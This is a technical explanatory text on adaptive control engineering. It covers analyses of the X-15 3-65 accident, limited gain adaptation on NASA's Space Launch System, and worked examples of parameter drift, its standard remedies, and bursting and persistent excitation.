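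In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA review, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) look for causes earlier in the flight and mostly outside the adaptive controller, concentrating on how the electrical, control and instrument failures combined and affected the pilot's decisions. They identify the latent cause as the managers' failure to require environmental tests of experimental equipment. The proximate cause, in their view, is that neither the aircraft's systems nor ground control alerted Adams to the possibility of control problems and false data. They treat the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as only a contributing factor. Yet they also attribute the destruction of the aircraft to loads from the oscillation that the MH-96 induced, and they think disengaging the system when Adams changed sticks would probably have prevented it.

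These accounts disagree more about which event to call the cause than about what happened in the last seventeen seconds. The recordings support NASA's sequence, in which noise lowered the gains and disabled the rockets well before the spin. They also support the older complaint about the adaptive element, because the gains went to maximum in the spin and the pitch gain then failed to come down normally. In a fixed-gain X-15, the gains could not have risen on their own, but the aircraft might not have survived the dive either.

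The recordings do not fully explain why the gain stayed high in the dive, and Thompson and Welsh left open whether the pilot's commands or the system's own were responsible. The recordings also cannot show what Adams believed about his heading. The accident board speculated that he was prone to a form of spatial disorientation. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that this had affected his flying during the climb or the experiments, and thought his later inputs fitted a misread display.

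Thompson was confident that turning the gain down by hand would have ended the oscillation, and wrote that Adams knew the procedure. But Adams had no indication that the control system was at fault, and he had only seventeen seconds to work that out while the aircraft pitched violently.

### Limited adaptation on the Space Launch System

NASA borrowed from the X-15 for the Space Launch System, the rocket of its Artemis Moon programme. Engineers choose the gains of the rocket's conventional controller before flight, and an extra component, adaptive augmenting control, multiplies the total gain by a factor that changes during the launch. NASA says this component strengthens the response when the tracking error becomes excessive and weakens it when unwanted frequencies appear. The second is essentially the MH-96's method. *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode*, by VanZwieten,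 Gilligan and colleagues, says the component is meant to cope with extreme departures from the expected flight.

The main difference is how much the adaptation is allowed to change the gain. The MH-96 had to cover everything from near-vacuum to dense air, so its maximum gain was far above the critical value for much of the flight. On the new rocket, the factor stays between fixed limits around a gain that already works. (This is the simplest case of what control engineers call projection.) Suppose the conventional controller is stable at anything from half to twice its normal gain. If the rocket behaves roughly as its designers expected, a factor that stays in this range and changes slowly cannot make the loop unstable, even if bad measurements push it to one end. The lower limit matters too, because this rocket can also become unstable when the gain is too low. But the limits also prevent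 the adaptation from fixing a fault that needs a bigger change.

In 2013 NASA tested the adaptive component on an F/A-18 jet, using software that made the jet pitch at the rocket's rate. The jet flew more than 100 trajectories that imitated launches. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) identifies the component's first flight on the rocket as Artemis I, which launched on 16 November 2022. *NASA flight software for SLS navigates through clean first launch* (Sloss, 2023) reported that early checks found no faults in the vehicle's hardware or software. The adaptive component has very little to correct when a launch goes to plan, so Artemis I is only weak evidence of how it would perform in an emergency.

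## Parameter drift under small disturbances, and the remedies for it

Fixed limits like those on the Space Launch System's gain also guard against *parameter drift*, in which a small disturbance slowly moves a controller's parameters away from good values while its performance still looks good. The error can even shrink as the parameters get worse. Engineers have five standard remedies, but these reduce accuracy or slow learning, and some require knowledge the designer may not have.

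### A gain that grows while the error shrinks

Let $x$ be the difference between a machine's speed and its set speed. The controller pushes back with a force $u = -\theta x$, and a disturbance $d$, such as wind or a slope, pushes too:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\theta x + d, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = x^2.$$

The second equation raises the gain $\theta$ as long as there is any error. Without a disturbance this works well, because $x$ goes to zero and $\theta$ settles. Now let $x$ start at 1 and $\theta$ at 5, with the disturbance

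$$d = 5(1+t)^{-1/5} - 0.4(1+t)^{-7/5},$$

which starts at 4.6 and fades to zero. The exact solution is

$$x = (1+t)^{-2/5}, \qquad \theta = 5(1+t)^{1/5}.$$

As the error $x$ shrinks to zero, the gain $\theta$ grows without bound, because the error shrinks too slowly for its square to have a finite integral over time. After 100 seconds $x$ is 0.16 and $\theta$ is 12.6, and after a day they are 0.011 and 49. An engineer who watched only the error would see steady improvement.

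An infinite gain does no harm in these equations, but real machines respond with a delay. Suppose the designer overlooked a delay of 0.05 seconds between the controller's command and the push. With the gain held fixed, the loop is stable only if $0.05\,\theta < \pi/2$, which puts the limit at about $\theta = 31.4$. The drifting gain reaches this limit at about $t = 9{,}800$ seconds (2 hours and 43 minutes), when the error is 0.025, a fortieth of its starting value. From then on, oscillations grow and raise the gain faster, and the rule cannot lower it because $x^2$ is never negative.

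The disturbance in this example has an odd formula so that the solution is exact, but a steady wind also causes drift. If $d$ is constant, $x$ settles near $d/\theta$, so the gain rises at about $d^2/\theta^2$. With $d = 1$, the gain reaches 31.4 after just under three hours. With $d = 0.1$, it takes twelve days, so a week of testing would not reveal the problem.

### Why the stability proof no longer holds

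For the undisturbed loop, a suitable Lyapunov function is

$$V = x^2 + (\theta - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is any positive number. With the disturbance included, its rate of change is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -2cx^2 + 2xd.$$

If $d$ is zero, $V$ never increases, so both $x$ and $\theta$ stay bounded. If $d$ is not zero, the second term can outweigh the first whenever $|x|$ is smaller than $|d|/c$, which is when the controller is controlling $x$ well. No term in the expression becomes more negative as $\theta$ moves away from $c$, so $V$ can keep growing as $\theta$ drifts, even while $x$ stays small.

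Annaswamy and Fradkov compare parameter drift to wind-up, a familiar fault of controllers that add up past errors. An adaptive parameter is also a running total, and a disturbance can keep adding to it indefinitely.

Bo Egardt's 1979 book *Stability of Adaptive Controllers* showed that a bounded disturbance can make an adaptive loop unstable, just as the general stability proofs for undisturbed plants were appearing. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (Ioannou and Kokotovic, 1984) analysed drift as one of five kinds of instability and gave a modified controller that avoids all five under certain conditions. The guarantee holds for starting points within a limited region, which grows as the unmodelled dynamics become faster. *Disturbance instabilities in an adaptive system* (Riedle, Cyr and Kokotovic, 1984) showed that a constant disturbance that switches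 only rarely, but keeps switching, can drive stable parameters to infinity, so the disturbance does not have to be active all the time.

Persistent excitation can prevent drift without any change to the update rule. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a proof that all signals stay bounded if the excitation is large enough compared with the disturbance. But in many applications the designer does not choose the commands that would provide this excitation, and the slow instability that Kokotovic and colleagues studied can occur even with it. The usual remedies therefore change the update rule.

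### Dead zone: no learning from small errors

A dead zone switches learning off when the error is below a threshold $\delta$:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \begin{cases} x^2 & \text{if } |x| > \delta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the gain in the first example stops after a little over five minutes at 15.8, about half the value at which the delayed loop becomes unstable. The error then keeps falling as the disturbance fades.

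The justification is clearest when the controller estimates an unknown number. If the disturbance can contribute at most $\delta$ to the error, a larger error must come partly from a wrong estimate, and the sign of the error shows which way to correct the estimate. A smaller error could come from the disturbance alone. The designer therefore has to know how large the disturbance can be. In the speed example, a steady disturbance of 1 and a threshold of 0.01 would send the gain towards 100, past the limit of 31.4.

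A dead zone also makes the controller ignore small errors that it could have corrected. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, simulated a plant with a disturbance of at most 0.5 and a dead-zone threshold of 0.6. The dead zone greatly reduced the largest errors, but average performance got worse, and with a command of 1 the error still peaked at almost 2. Tsakalis also proved that the dead zone's guarantee on the eventual error fails if the plant keeps changing. During a quiet period, the true parameters can move without affecting the error, which then jumps when the signals grow again.

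Dead zones also work poorly for vibrations, because an oscillating error passes through zero twice per cycle. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2026) instead uses a running average of the squared error. The controller stops learning when the square root of this average falls below a threshold, and resumes if it rises again. In simulation and on a physical cantilever beam, the parameters drifted without this rule after the controller had suppressed the vibration, and the vibration gradually got worse again. The rule kept the parameters bounded and the vibration suppressed.

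A newer design avoids the need to know how large the disturbance is. Karafyllis and Krstic (2025), in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, adjust a single number $z$ by

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \Gamma e^{-z}\max(V - \varepsilon,\, 0),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the adaptation rate, $V$ measures the plant's deviation and $\varepsilon$ is the deviation that the designer will accept. The controller's gain rises with $z$ until the deviation is acceptable, and then stays put. For the plants in their theorem this works against bounded disturbances of any size, and the designer needs to know only in which direction each control input acts. Karafyllis, Aslanidis and Krstic (2026), in *Partial-State Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control For Strict-Feedback Systems*, extend the method to plants with some unmodelled dynamics. In their equations, however, the plant's output drives these dynamics and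 the command acts without delay. An overlooked delay in the command is a different problem, and it could still make a high gain unstable. A designer who asks for a very small error may therefore get a gain that the real plant cannot tolerate.

### Sigma-modification: a constant pull

Sigma-modification, also called leakage, adds a pull towards a chosen value $\theta_0$:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = x^2 - \sigma(\theta - \theta_0).$$

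The constant $\sigma$ sets the strength of the pull, and designers often take $\theta_0 = 0$. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that such a correction is equivalent to penalising large parameters in the quantity that the rule is designed to minimise. Machine learning practitioners use the same penalty and call it regularisation.

The proof of boundedness repairs the gap in the earlier one. With $\theta_0 = 0$ and the same $V$ as before,

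$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -2cx^2 + 2xd - 2\sigma\theta(\theta - c).$$

Let $D$ be the largest size of the disturbance. Completing the square shows that $2xd$ is at most $cx^2 + D^2/c$, and that $-2\theta(\theta - c)$ is at most $-(\theta - c)^2 + c^2$. Therefore

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le -cx^2 - \sigma(\theta - c)^2 + \frac{D^2}{c} + \sigma c^2.$$

The first two terms become more negative as either deviation grows, and the last two are constants. So $V$ decreases whenever it is large enough, and both $x$ and $\theta$ stay bounded.

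In the first example, where $D = 4.6$, the inequality with $\sigma = 0.01$ and $c = 10$ implies that $V$ can never rise above 312, so the gain stays below 27.7. This is under the limit of 31.4, although the calculation leaves out the delay.

The designer can use the rule without knowing $D$, since some bound exists for every $D$. According to Karafyllis and Krstic, sigma-modification is the only one of the usual changes to the update rule that does not require a known bound on the parameters.

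Its cost is easiest to see in a plant that runs away without control and has no disturbance at all:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (1 - \theta)x, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = x^2 - 0.01\,\theta.$$

The controller needs a gain $\theta$ above 1 to drive $x$ to zero, and without the pull $\theta$ would settle there. With the pull, a small $x$ cannot keep the gain up, so the gain sinks below 1 and $x$ grows again. The two effects balance only at $\theta = 1$ and $x^2 = 0.01$, so the system settles at $x = 0.1$ instead of zero.

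The error can spike as the system approaches this balance. If $x$ starts at 1 and $\theta$ at 5, the error vanishes for several minutes and then briefly returns to almost 1, which is a form of bursting. Later swings are smaller.

A weaker pull reduces the remaining error, which equals $\sqrt{\sigma}$ in this example. But the bound from the proof grows roughly as $1/\sigma$, so a weaker pull also allows more drift. A better choice of $\theta_0$ can remove the error completely. With $\theta_0 = 2$ instead of 0, the system can rest at $x = 0$ and $\theta = 2$. However, the designer must then know roughly which gain the plant needs, and an adaptive controller is most useful when nobody knows this.

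### E-modification: a pull that fades with the error

E-modification takes its name from the tracking error $e$. It makes the pull proportional to the size of the error, which is $|x|$ here:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = x^2 - \sigma |x|\,\theta.$$

The pull is small when the error is small. If the runaway plant starts at $x = 1$ and $\theta = 2$ under this rule with $\sigma = 0.01$, the gain settles near 2.4 and the error goes to zero.

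Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, give a common proof sketch for this rule and sigma-modification. For the speed example it leads to

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le -2|x|\,\bigl[\,c|x| - D + \sigma\theta(\theta - c)\,\bigr].$$

The bracket is positive whenever $x$ or $\theta$ is large, so the rule keeps both bounded, and the designer again doesn't need to know $D$. But a lasting disturbance keeps the error above zero, so the pull keeps removing useful gain. The rule can also get stuck. If the runaway plant starts close to $x = 0.01$ and $\theta = 1$, it settles there because the pull and the learning term cancel.

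### Normalisation: a limit on learning speed

Normalisation is the division by signal size that protected the MIT rule against large constant commands. Its simplest version here is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \frac{x^2}{1 + x^2}.$$

The gain never rises by more than 1 per second, however large the error gets. This matters most for unmodelled dynamics. The proofs above assume that the disturbance has a fixed limit $D$, but the error from a neglected vibration has none, because it grows with the signals that excite it. Dividing by the size of the signals bounds this error's effect on the update.

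A neglected vibration can also continue after the signals that caused it have died down. The divisor therefore needs some memory. Tsakalis divides by $1 + n$, where

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = -0.75\,n + u^2 + y^2$$

and $u$ and $y$ are the plant's input and output. To choose the 0.75, a designer has to know roughly how quickly the neglected dynamics die out. The method slows learning when signals are large, which may be when the controller most needs to learn.

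Normalisation alone does not stop drift. When $x$ is small, $1 + x^2$ is almost 1, so normalisation barely changes the rule. In the first example, the gain still reaches 31.4, only a few minutes later than it would without normalisation. Designers therefore combine normalisation with one of the other remedies.

### Projection: parameters confined to a set

For one gain with only an upper limit, projection is the rule

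$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \theta = \theta_{\max} \text{ and the update would raise it},\\ x^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With several parameters, the designer chooses a fixed set of allowed values, and projection removes only the part of the update that points out of that set. Matsutani and colleagues use a smoother version that removes this part gradually within a thin layer at the set's edge.

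This rule avoids the bias of sigma-modification because it does nothing to parameters inside the set and, at the edge, blocks only movement that would take them out of it. If the set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and includes the correct parameters, blocking this movement cannot increase $V$. With a limit of 3, the runaway plant's error goes to exactly zero when it starts again from $x = 1$ and $\theta = 2$.

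The parameters stay bounded regardless of the error, which makes the rest of the proof easier. Matsutani and colleagues use this to prove that all signals stay bounded from any starting state of the plant, even with certain unmodelled dynamics. They argue that the other modifications could not have given this result. Their theorem for time delays is much narrower, because its condition essentially requires a plant that is already stable without control.

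The guarantee depends on the set. If the set is too small, it excludes the parameters that the plant needs. With a limit of 0.8, the runaway plant never gets enough gain, and its error doubles every three and a half seconds. Sigma-modification would have held the same plant at 0.1, because a growing error can always overcome its pull on the gain. If the set is too large, it gives little protection. A limit of 40 in the first example would not stop the gain from passing 31.4. To choose a safe limit in that example, the designer needs to know about the delay that the model leaves out.

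Tsakalis's simulations show the danger of a large set. The set contained the correct parameters, but also some that made the loop unstable, and a disturbance of no more than 0.5 pushed the parameters towards these. Tsakalis then shrank the set during operation by ruling out parameters that the measurements contradicted. This reduced the largest errors without lowering average performance as the dead zone did. But the method assumes that the plant does not change, and if the disturbance is larger than the designer assumed, it can rule out every possible parameter.

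### The remedies on the same disturbance

The table compares the rules on the first example at $t = 9{,}800$ seconds, when the original gain reaches the limit for the delayed loop. The dead zone has a threshold of 0.1, both kinds of leakage use $\sigma = 0.01$ and pull towards zero, and projection has a limit of 20.

| Rule | Gain $\theta$ | Error $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.4 | 0.025 |
| Normalisation | 31.3 | 0.025 |
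| Projection | 20 | 0.040 |
| Dead zone | 15.8 | 0.050 |
| E-modification | 9.0 | 0.089 |
| Sigma-modification | 4.0 | 0.20 |

The rules that stop the drift all produce larger errors than the original rule, so comparing them only by error would favour the controller that is about to become unstable. How these rules rank by error depends on their settings. For example, a smaller $\sigma$ would leave sigma-modification with a higher gain and a smaller error.

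The best remedy depends mostly on what the designer knows. Sanei and French (2004), in *Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control*, compared dead zones with projection by their worst-case cost while the controller is still settling. The dead zone does better if the designer knows a limit on the disturbance but has only a very cautious estimate of the plant's uncertainty. That makes sense, because a cautious estimate leads to a large projection set. Some designs use both. *Adaptive Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems* (November 2026) does so for plants that change over time, without requiring persistent excitation.

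### The same remedies in neural controllers

A neural controller replaces a few gains with a network's weights, which can drift in the same way. NASA and Boeing flew one on a modified F-15 between 2006 and 2008. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, report that engineers added dead zones to the controller's learning rule for smoother operation, and a term that shrinks the weights, much as leakage does, to counter over-fitting. Their textbook, from November 2026, still has a section on such changes to learning rules.

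*Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (Calme, Salley and colleagues, 2026) uses sigma-modification almost unchanged. The controller tilts a platform of the kind that steers a rocket by turning its engine. A small network learns to compensate for friction and slack in the two actuators, and the leak keeps its six weights from drifting. If all the weights learn at the same rate, the size of the weight vector is provably at most about $3.5/\sigma$ in the long run. This bound holds for any disturbance because the controller passes the error through a function that levels off, which limits how strongly even a huge error can push the weights.

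In tests on the real platform, online learning reduced the error measure by 10% compared with the same controller without learning, and used no more control effort. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the leak. Calme and colleagues accept that the leak leaves some error, and note that a very strong leak pulls the weights back towards zero, erasing most of what the network has learned.

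The network in this controller is also unusually simple. It learns only the weights on a set of fixed internal functions, so its output is a weighted sum of those functions, as in classical adaptive control. Annaswamy and Fradkov found very few results for networks that also adjust their inner layers while controlling a plant, because convergence is then very hard to prove.

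## Bursting: sudden instability after long normal operation

Anderson describes reports of adaptive systems that worked well for about a week, oscillated violently for a short time, and then worked well again. Engineers call this *bursting*. It begins with the same slow movement of parameters as drift, but the instability produces the varied data that correct the parameters. The system then recovers, and the process can start again.

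### Estimates that move without affecting performance

Anderson explains the reports with the plant

$$y' + cy = bu,$$

where $u$ is the controller's command, $y$ is the output, and $b$ and $c$ are unknown. The controller estimates them as $\hat b$ and $\hat c$. It then computes the command that would bring $y$ to the set point $r$ with a decay rate of 3 if the estimates were right:

$$u = \frac{(\hat c - 3)\,y + 3r}{\hat b}.$$

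Once the output has settled, $y'$ is zero and $y/u = b/c$, so constant signals reveal only the ratio $b/c$. If $b = c = 1$, the estimates 1 and 1 fit the data perfectly, but so do 10 and 10, or any other pair on the line $\hat b = \hat c$. For any pair on this line, the real loop obeys

$$y' = -\frac{3}{\hat b}\,(y - r).$$

The number $-3/\hat b$ is the loop's *pole*, the rate at which deviations grow or shrink. It is $-3$ at $\hat b = 1$, as the designer intended, but $+30$ at $\hat b = -0.1$, where a deviation of 0.001 grows to 1 in less than a quarter of a second.

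As long as $y$ stays at $r$, the error is zero everywhere on the line, so nothing stops noise from moving the estimates along it. Suppose noise moves $\hat b$ up or down by 0.1 at random every hour. Such a random walk typically takes about 100 steps to cover a distance of 1, so $\hat b$ could go from 1 to 0 in about four days. When $\hat b$ becomes negative, the output moves away from the set point. The signals are then no longer constant, and only estimates near the true values fit them. The learning rule moves the estimates back toward those values, the loop becomes stable, and the output settles again.

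If the designer knows $b$ is positive, projection would prevent this burst by keeping $\hat b$ above some positive limit, which also keeps the pole negative. With more parameters, a safe set is often harder to find.

### Persistent excitation

Persistent excitation is the condition that rules out such a line. Let $\varphi(t)$ be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, which is $(-y, u)$ for the parameters $(c, b)$ in Anderson's plant. The signals are persistently exciting if there are positive numbers $T$ and $\varepsilon$ such that

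$$\int_t^{t+T} \varphi(\tau)\,\varphi(\tau)^{\mathsf T}\, d\tau \;\ge\; \varepsilon I \qquad \text{for all } t \ge 0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In words, in every time window of length $T$, the data must contain at least a fixed amount of information about every possible combination of the parameters.

In Anderson's plant, the doubtful combination is the one that changes $b$ and $c$ while preserving their ratio. Information about it comes from the signal $-cy + bu$, which equals $y'$. The information in a window is therefore proportional to the integral of $(y')^2$ over that window, so a constant output provides none.

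For linear plants, engineers can calculate how many frequencies the command must contain. A constant command counts as one and each sine wave counts as two, because engineers can measure both an amplitude and a delay in the plant's response to a sine wave. The total must be at least the number of unknown parameters, so a plant with ten unknown parameters needs five sine waves. Anderson's plant has two unknown parameters, so one sine wave is enough. With $b = c = 1$ and $u = \sin t$, the output has an amplitude of 0.71 and lags by 45 degrees. If both parameters were 2, the amplitude would be 0.89 and the lag 27 degrees.

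The condition is hard to guarantee outside such cases. Parikh, Kamalapurkar and Dixon (2015), in *Integral Concurrent Learning*, note that nobody can ensure it in advance for nonlinear systems. *Modular Lie Algebraic PDE Control of Multibody Flexible Manipulators* (2026) proves stability for flexible robot arms under this condition, but notes that the designer cannot enforce it through the controller because it depends on how the whole control loop behaves. The condition also covers all future time, so past data cannot confirm it.

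### Repeated bursts from one wrong parameter

Bursting can occur with a single unknown parameter, as Åström shows in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*. The plant moves in discrete steps:

$$y(t+1) = \theta_0\, y(t) + u(t) + a.$$

The controller's model leaves out $a$. It estimates $\theta_0$ as $\hat\theta$ and applies $u = y_0 - \hat\theta y$, which would bring the output to the set point $y_0$ in one step if $a$ were zero and the estimate correct. The error in the model's prediction is

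$$e(t+1) = (\theta_0 - \hat\theta(t))\,y(t) + a,$$

and the learning rule is

$$\hat\theta(t+1) = \hat\theta(t) + \frac{\gamma\, y(t)\, e(t+1)}{\alpha + y(t)^2}.$$

Substituting the command into the plant gives $y(t+1) = y_0 + e(t+1)$. The system is at rest when $e = 0$, so $y = y_0$ and $\hat\theta = \theta_0 + a/y_0$. The output is then exactly right even though the parameter estimate is wrong by $a/y_0$.

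To find out whether the system stays there, let $Y$ and $\Theta$ be small deviations of the output and the estimate from these values, and let $p = \gamma y_0^2/(\alpha + y_0^2)$. To a first approximation,

$$Y(t+1) = -\frac{a}{y_0}\,Y(t) - y_0\,\Theta(t), \qquad \Theta(t+1) = \Theta(t) + \frac{p}{y_0}\,Y(t+1).$$

If each step multiplies both deviations by the same number $\lambda$, these equations require

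$$\lambda^2 + \left(\frac{a}{y_0} + p - 1\right)\lambda - \frac{a}{y_0} = 0.$$

The deviations die out if both solutions lie between $-1$ and 1. As $a$ increases from zero, one solution falls until it reaches $-1$, where the output alternates above and below the set point without settling. Putting $\lambda = -1$ into the equation gives

$$\frac{a}{y_0} = 1 - \frac{p}{2}.$$

With $\alpha = \gamma = 0.1$ and $y_0 = 1$, $p$ is $1/11$, so the limit is $a = 21/22$, or about 0.955.

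Suppose $a = 1$, the estimate starts at its resting value, and the output starts at 1.1 instead of 1. The output then alternates around 1 with growing swings, and after about 30 steps it jumps between $-0.2$ and 2.2. These large swings reduce the parameter's error from about 1.2 to 0.73, and the swings die down. The error then grows again, and the next burst comes 22 steps after the first. The recovery is reliable because the neglected term $a$ matters little when the signals are large.

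An error of 0.955 is nearly as large as the set point of 1, but the limit depends mostly on the ratio $a/y_0$, so with a set point of 0.1 an error of 0.1 is enough. España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, studied an almost identical loop, in which the neglected term could represent a misaligned actuator. For small disturbances, their analysis and simulations indicated no bursting when the set point was larger than the disturbance. When the set point was smaller and had the opposite sign, bursts persisted and some solutions grew without limit. They pointed out that a regulator normally works with both the set point and the disturbance near zero, where a slight change in either can alter the behaviour completely.

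A constant nonzero set point is persistently exciting for one parameter, so both examples satisfy the formal condition, yet they can still burst. As with drift, varied signals help only if they are also strong compared with the effects the model leaves out.

Åström also shows that noise can cause bursts without an unstable resting point. Sensor noise enters the parameters through the learning rule, so the loop's own coefficients fluctuate. In the simplest model,

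$$dx = -x\,dt + x\,dw_1 + dw_2,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are random walks. If they are independent and $w_1$ has a variance of 1 per unit of time, $x$ is more than five standard deviations from zero about 0.3% of the time. That is over 5,000 times as often as under a normal distribution. If the variance of $w_1$ is above 2, the variance of $x$ is infinite.

### Why a different algorithm may not help

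Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) recommended input signals with many frequencies. A reviewer objected that certain algorithms from a 1981 book did not burst. Tsakalis later argued that bursting follows from the estimator's objective, so every algorithm with the same objective is vulnerable.

Let the measurements be $y = w^{\mathsf T}\theta^* + d$, where $w$ contains known signals, $\theta^*$ the true parameters and $d$ a disturbance no larger than $D$. Choose any wrong parameters $\theta_w$. During a quiet period, keep the signals so small that $w^{\mathsf T}(\theta_w - \theta^*)$ never exceeds $D$ in size, and let the disturbance equal this quantity. The measurements are then

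$$y = w^{\mathsf T}\theta^* + w^{\mathsf T}(\theta_w - \theta^*) = w^{\mathsf T}\theta_w,$$

exactly as if $\theta_w$ were true. The signals can be persistently exciting all this time, only weakly. An algorithm that finds the right parameters from perfect, persistently exciting data must therefore converge to $\theta_w$. When the signals return to their normal size $W$, the error can jump to about $W\,|\theta_w - \theta^*|$.

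Suppose $W = 1$ and the wrong parameters are 3 away from the true ones. With $D = 0.01$, the quiet signals must stay below about 0.003, and the error then jumps to 3. With $D = 0.001$, the quiet signals must be ten times smaller, but the error still jumps to 3. The size of the burst depends on how wrong the parameters can become, and a smaller disturbance does not reduce it.

This is a worst case, since few disturbances match the signals so precisely. But Tsakalis notes that unmodelled dynamics, whose contribution does follow the signals, can produce the same effect. In a control loop, the result can be worse than a large estimation error, because the wrong parameters may also make the loop temporarily unstable.

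The argument does not cover leakage (sigma-modification) directly, because leakage keeps the estimates from reaching the true values even with perfect data. In the quiet period it actually helps. For one parameter with a constant signal $w$ and a leak of strength $\sigma$ towards $\theta_0$, the estimate settles at

$$\frac{w^2\theta_w + \sigma\theta_0}{w^2 + \sigma}.$$

If $w$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.01, the disturbance moves the estimate only 1% of the way from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_w$. But by the same calculation, weak data hardly influence the estimate, so a quiet system ends up near $\theta_0$ even if $\theta_0$ doesn't stabilise the plant. *Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification* (Hsu and Costa, 1987) showed that leakage can cause bursting by itself, as it did with the runaway plant. *Bifurcations and chaos in a periodically forced prototype adaptive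 control system* (Kuznetsov and Piccardi, 1994) found that leakage kept every signal bounded in a simple system with a periodic disturbance or command, but that the behaviour could be chaotic.

### Learning less

One remedy is to stop learning when the data are uninformative. A controller can compute the persistent excitation integral over a recent window and freeze its parameters if the data contain too little information about even one combination of them. A dead zone is simpler, but it stops learning based only on the size of the error.

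España and Praly calculated how wide a dead zone must be in their example. To guarantee that the parameter never leaves the stable range, the controller must ignore every error smaller than the sum of the set point and the disturbance. With a disturbance of 1 and a set point of 0.5, it must ignore errors up to 1.5, three times the set point. They thought a much narrower zone would very probably work. For these numbers and a small learning step, it would be a little over 0.25.

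A controller that estimates fewer parameters needs fewer frequencies in its input signal. If the designer fixes $\hat c$ for Anderson's plant and estimates only $b$, any nonzero constant signal is enough. A wrong $\hat c$ then does limited damage, because the pole settles at $-3c/\hat c$. If $\hat c$ is fixed at 1 and the true value is 1.5, the loop responds 50% faster than intended but remains stable. However, Åström's controller bursts because its model has too few parameters, and its one estimate has to compensate for the missing $a$. Removing a parameter is safe only if the designer knows its value fairly well or if an error in it has little effect.

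### Probing against control

The designer can also add a test signal to the command, but this creates Feldbaum's conflict between probing the plant and controlling it. A test signal that makes the output of Anderson's plant swing by $A$ at frequency $\omega$ supplies information about the doubtful combination at an average rate proportional to $A^2\omega^2/2$. Smaller, faster swings can supply as much information as larger, slower ones, but unmodelled dynamics usually matter most at high frequencies.

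A simple calculation shows the cost. The swing adds $A^2/2$ to the mean squared error. For a given amount of noise and a fixed window of data, the variance of the estimates is proportional to $1/A^2$, so let the error that they cause be $C/A^2$. The total is

$$\frac{A^2}{2} + \frac{C}{A^2},$$

which is smallest when $A^4 = 2C$. At that point the two terms are equal, so half of the remaining error comes from the test signal.

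Feldbaum's ideal controller chooses each command to minimise the expected cost over the whole future, including the benefit of what the command will reveal. Instead of using a fixed swing, it probes more when it is uncertain and has time left to use the knowledge. Engineers can compute these commands exactly only for very small problems, because they must consider all the measurements that might follow each command.

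Designers often choose a test signal by judgement. *Online Approximate Optimal Station Keeping of a Marine Craft* (2017), which is about holding a vessel in place against a current, notes that a test signal pushes the vessel out of position. Tsakalis still considered probing with a test signal a potentially viable strategy if nothing else removes bursts. He expected the best achievable peak error to be of the same order as the worst disturbance, which is much better than a burst whose size is unrelated to the disturbance. He thought the difficulty was finding a rule for the signal's strength that is not far too cautious.

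### Learning from stored data

In *concurrent learning*, a controller stores selected informative measurements and keeps learning from them along with the current one. Chowdhary developed the method in *Concurrent learning for convergence in adaptive control without persistency of excitation* and tested it in flight on unmanned aircraft.

For Anderson's plant, a record contains the signals $\varphi_j = (-y_j, u_j)$ and the rate of change $y'_j$ at one moment. The stored data add this term to the learning rule:

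$$\Gamma \sum_j \varphi_j\left(y'_j - \varphi_j^{\mathsf T}\hat\theta\right),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the adaptation rate and $\hat\theta$ contains the two estimates. If the records are exact, this term reduces the mistake in the estimates at rates that depend on the matrix $\Omega = \sum_j \varphi_j\varphi_j^{\mathsf T}$. A single record from steady operation, with $y = u = 1$, leaves the usual line of possible estimates. Adding one from start-up, with $y = 0$ and $u = 1$, removes it. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Omega$ is then 0.38, so with $\Gamma = 1$ even the slowest part of the mistake halves every 1.8 seconds, while the output stays perfectly still.

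The controller can check this condition while it runs, because the condition requires only as many independent records as there are parameters. In *A Singular Value Maximizing Data Recording Algorithm for Concurrent Learning*, Chowdhary and Johnson also showed that the choice of records matters. They simulated wing rock, a rolling oscillation that occurs when an aircraft's wings stall unevenly, with six unknown parameters. Without stored data, the parameters stopped at wrong values once the aircraft was steady. When records were chosen to make the smallest singular value of the stored data as large as possible, the parameters converged within 20 seconds, even though the aircraft had already come to rest. When the memory instead kept the first sufficiently different records, the parameters had not converged after 40 seconds.

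The method needs $y'_j$, which few systems measure directly. Parikh and colleagues replaced it with the change in the output over a short interval. In 200 simulated runs with noisy measurements, this reduced average tracking errors by more than half compared with estimating $y'_j$.

These proofs assume that the true parameters are constant. If ice forms on a wing, the parameters change, and the stored data pull the estimates towards the old values. Chowdhary and Johnson clear the memory after such a change, so the controller again needs fresh excitation. It must also detect the change, which it cannot do if the change has no effect on the current signals.

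### Neural controllers that remove their own data

In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) finds the same conflict in neural networks that learn inside a control loop, and calls it the "Identifiability Trap". When the network stabilises the plant, it loses the variation it needs to learn how the plant behaves. Lippi suggests that the network may need a store of past experience when conditions change abruptly.

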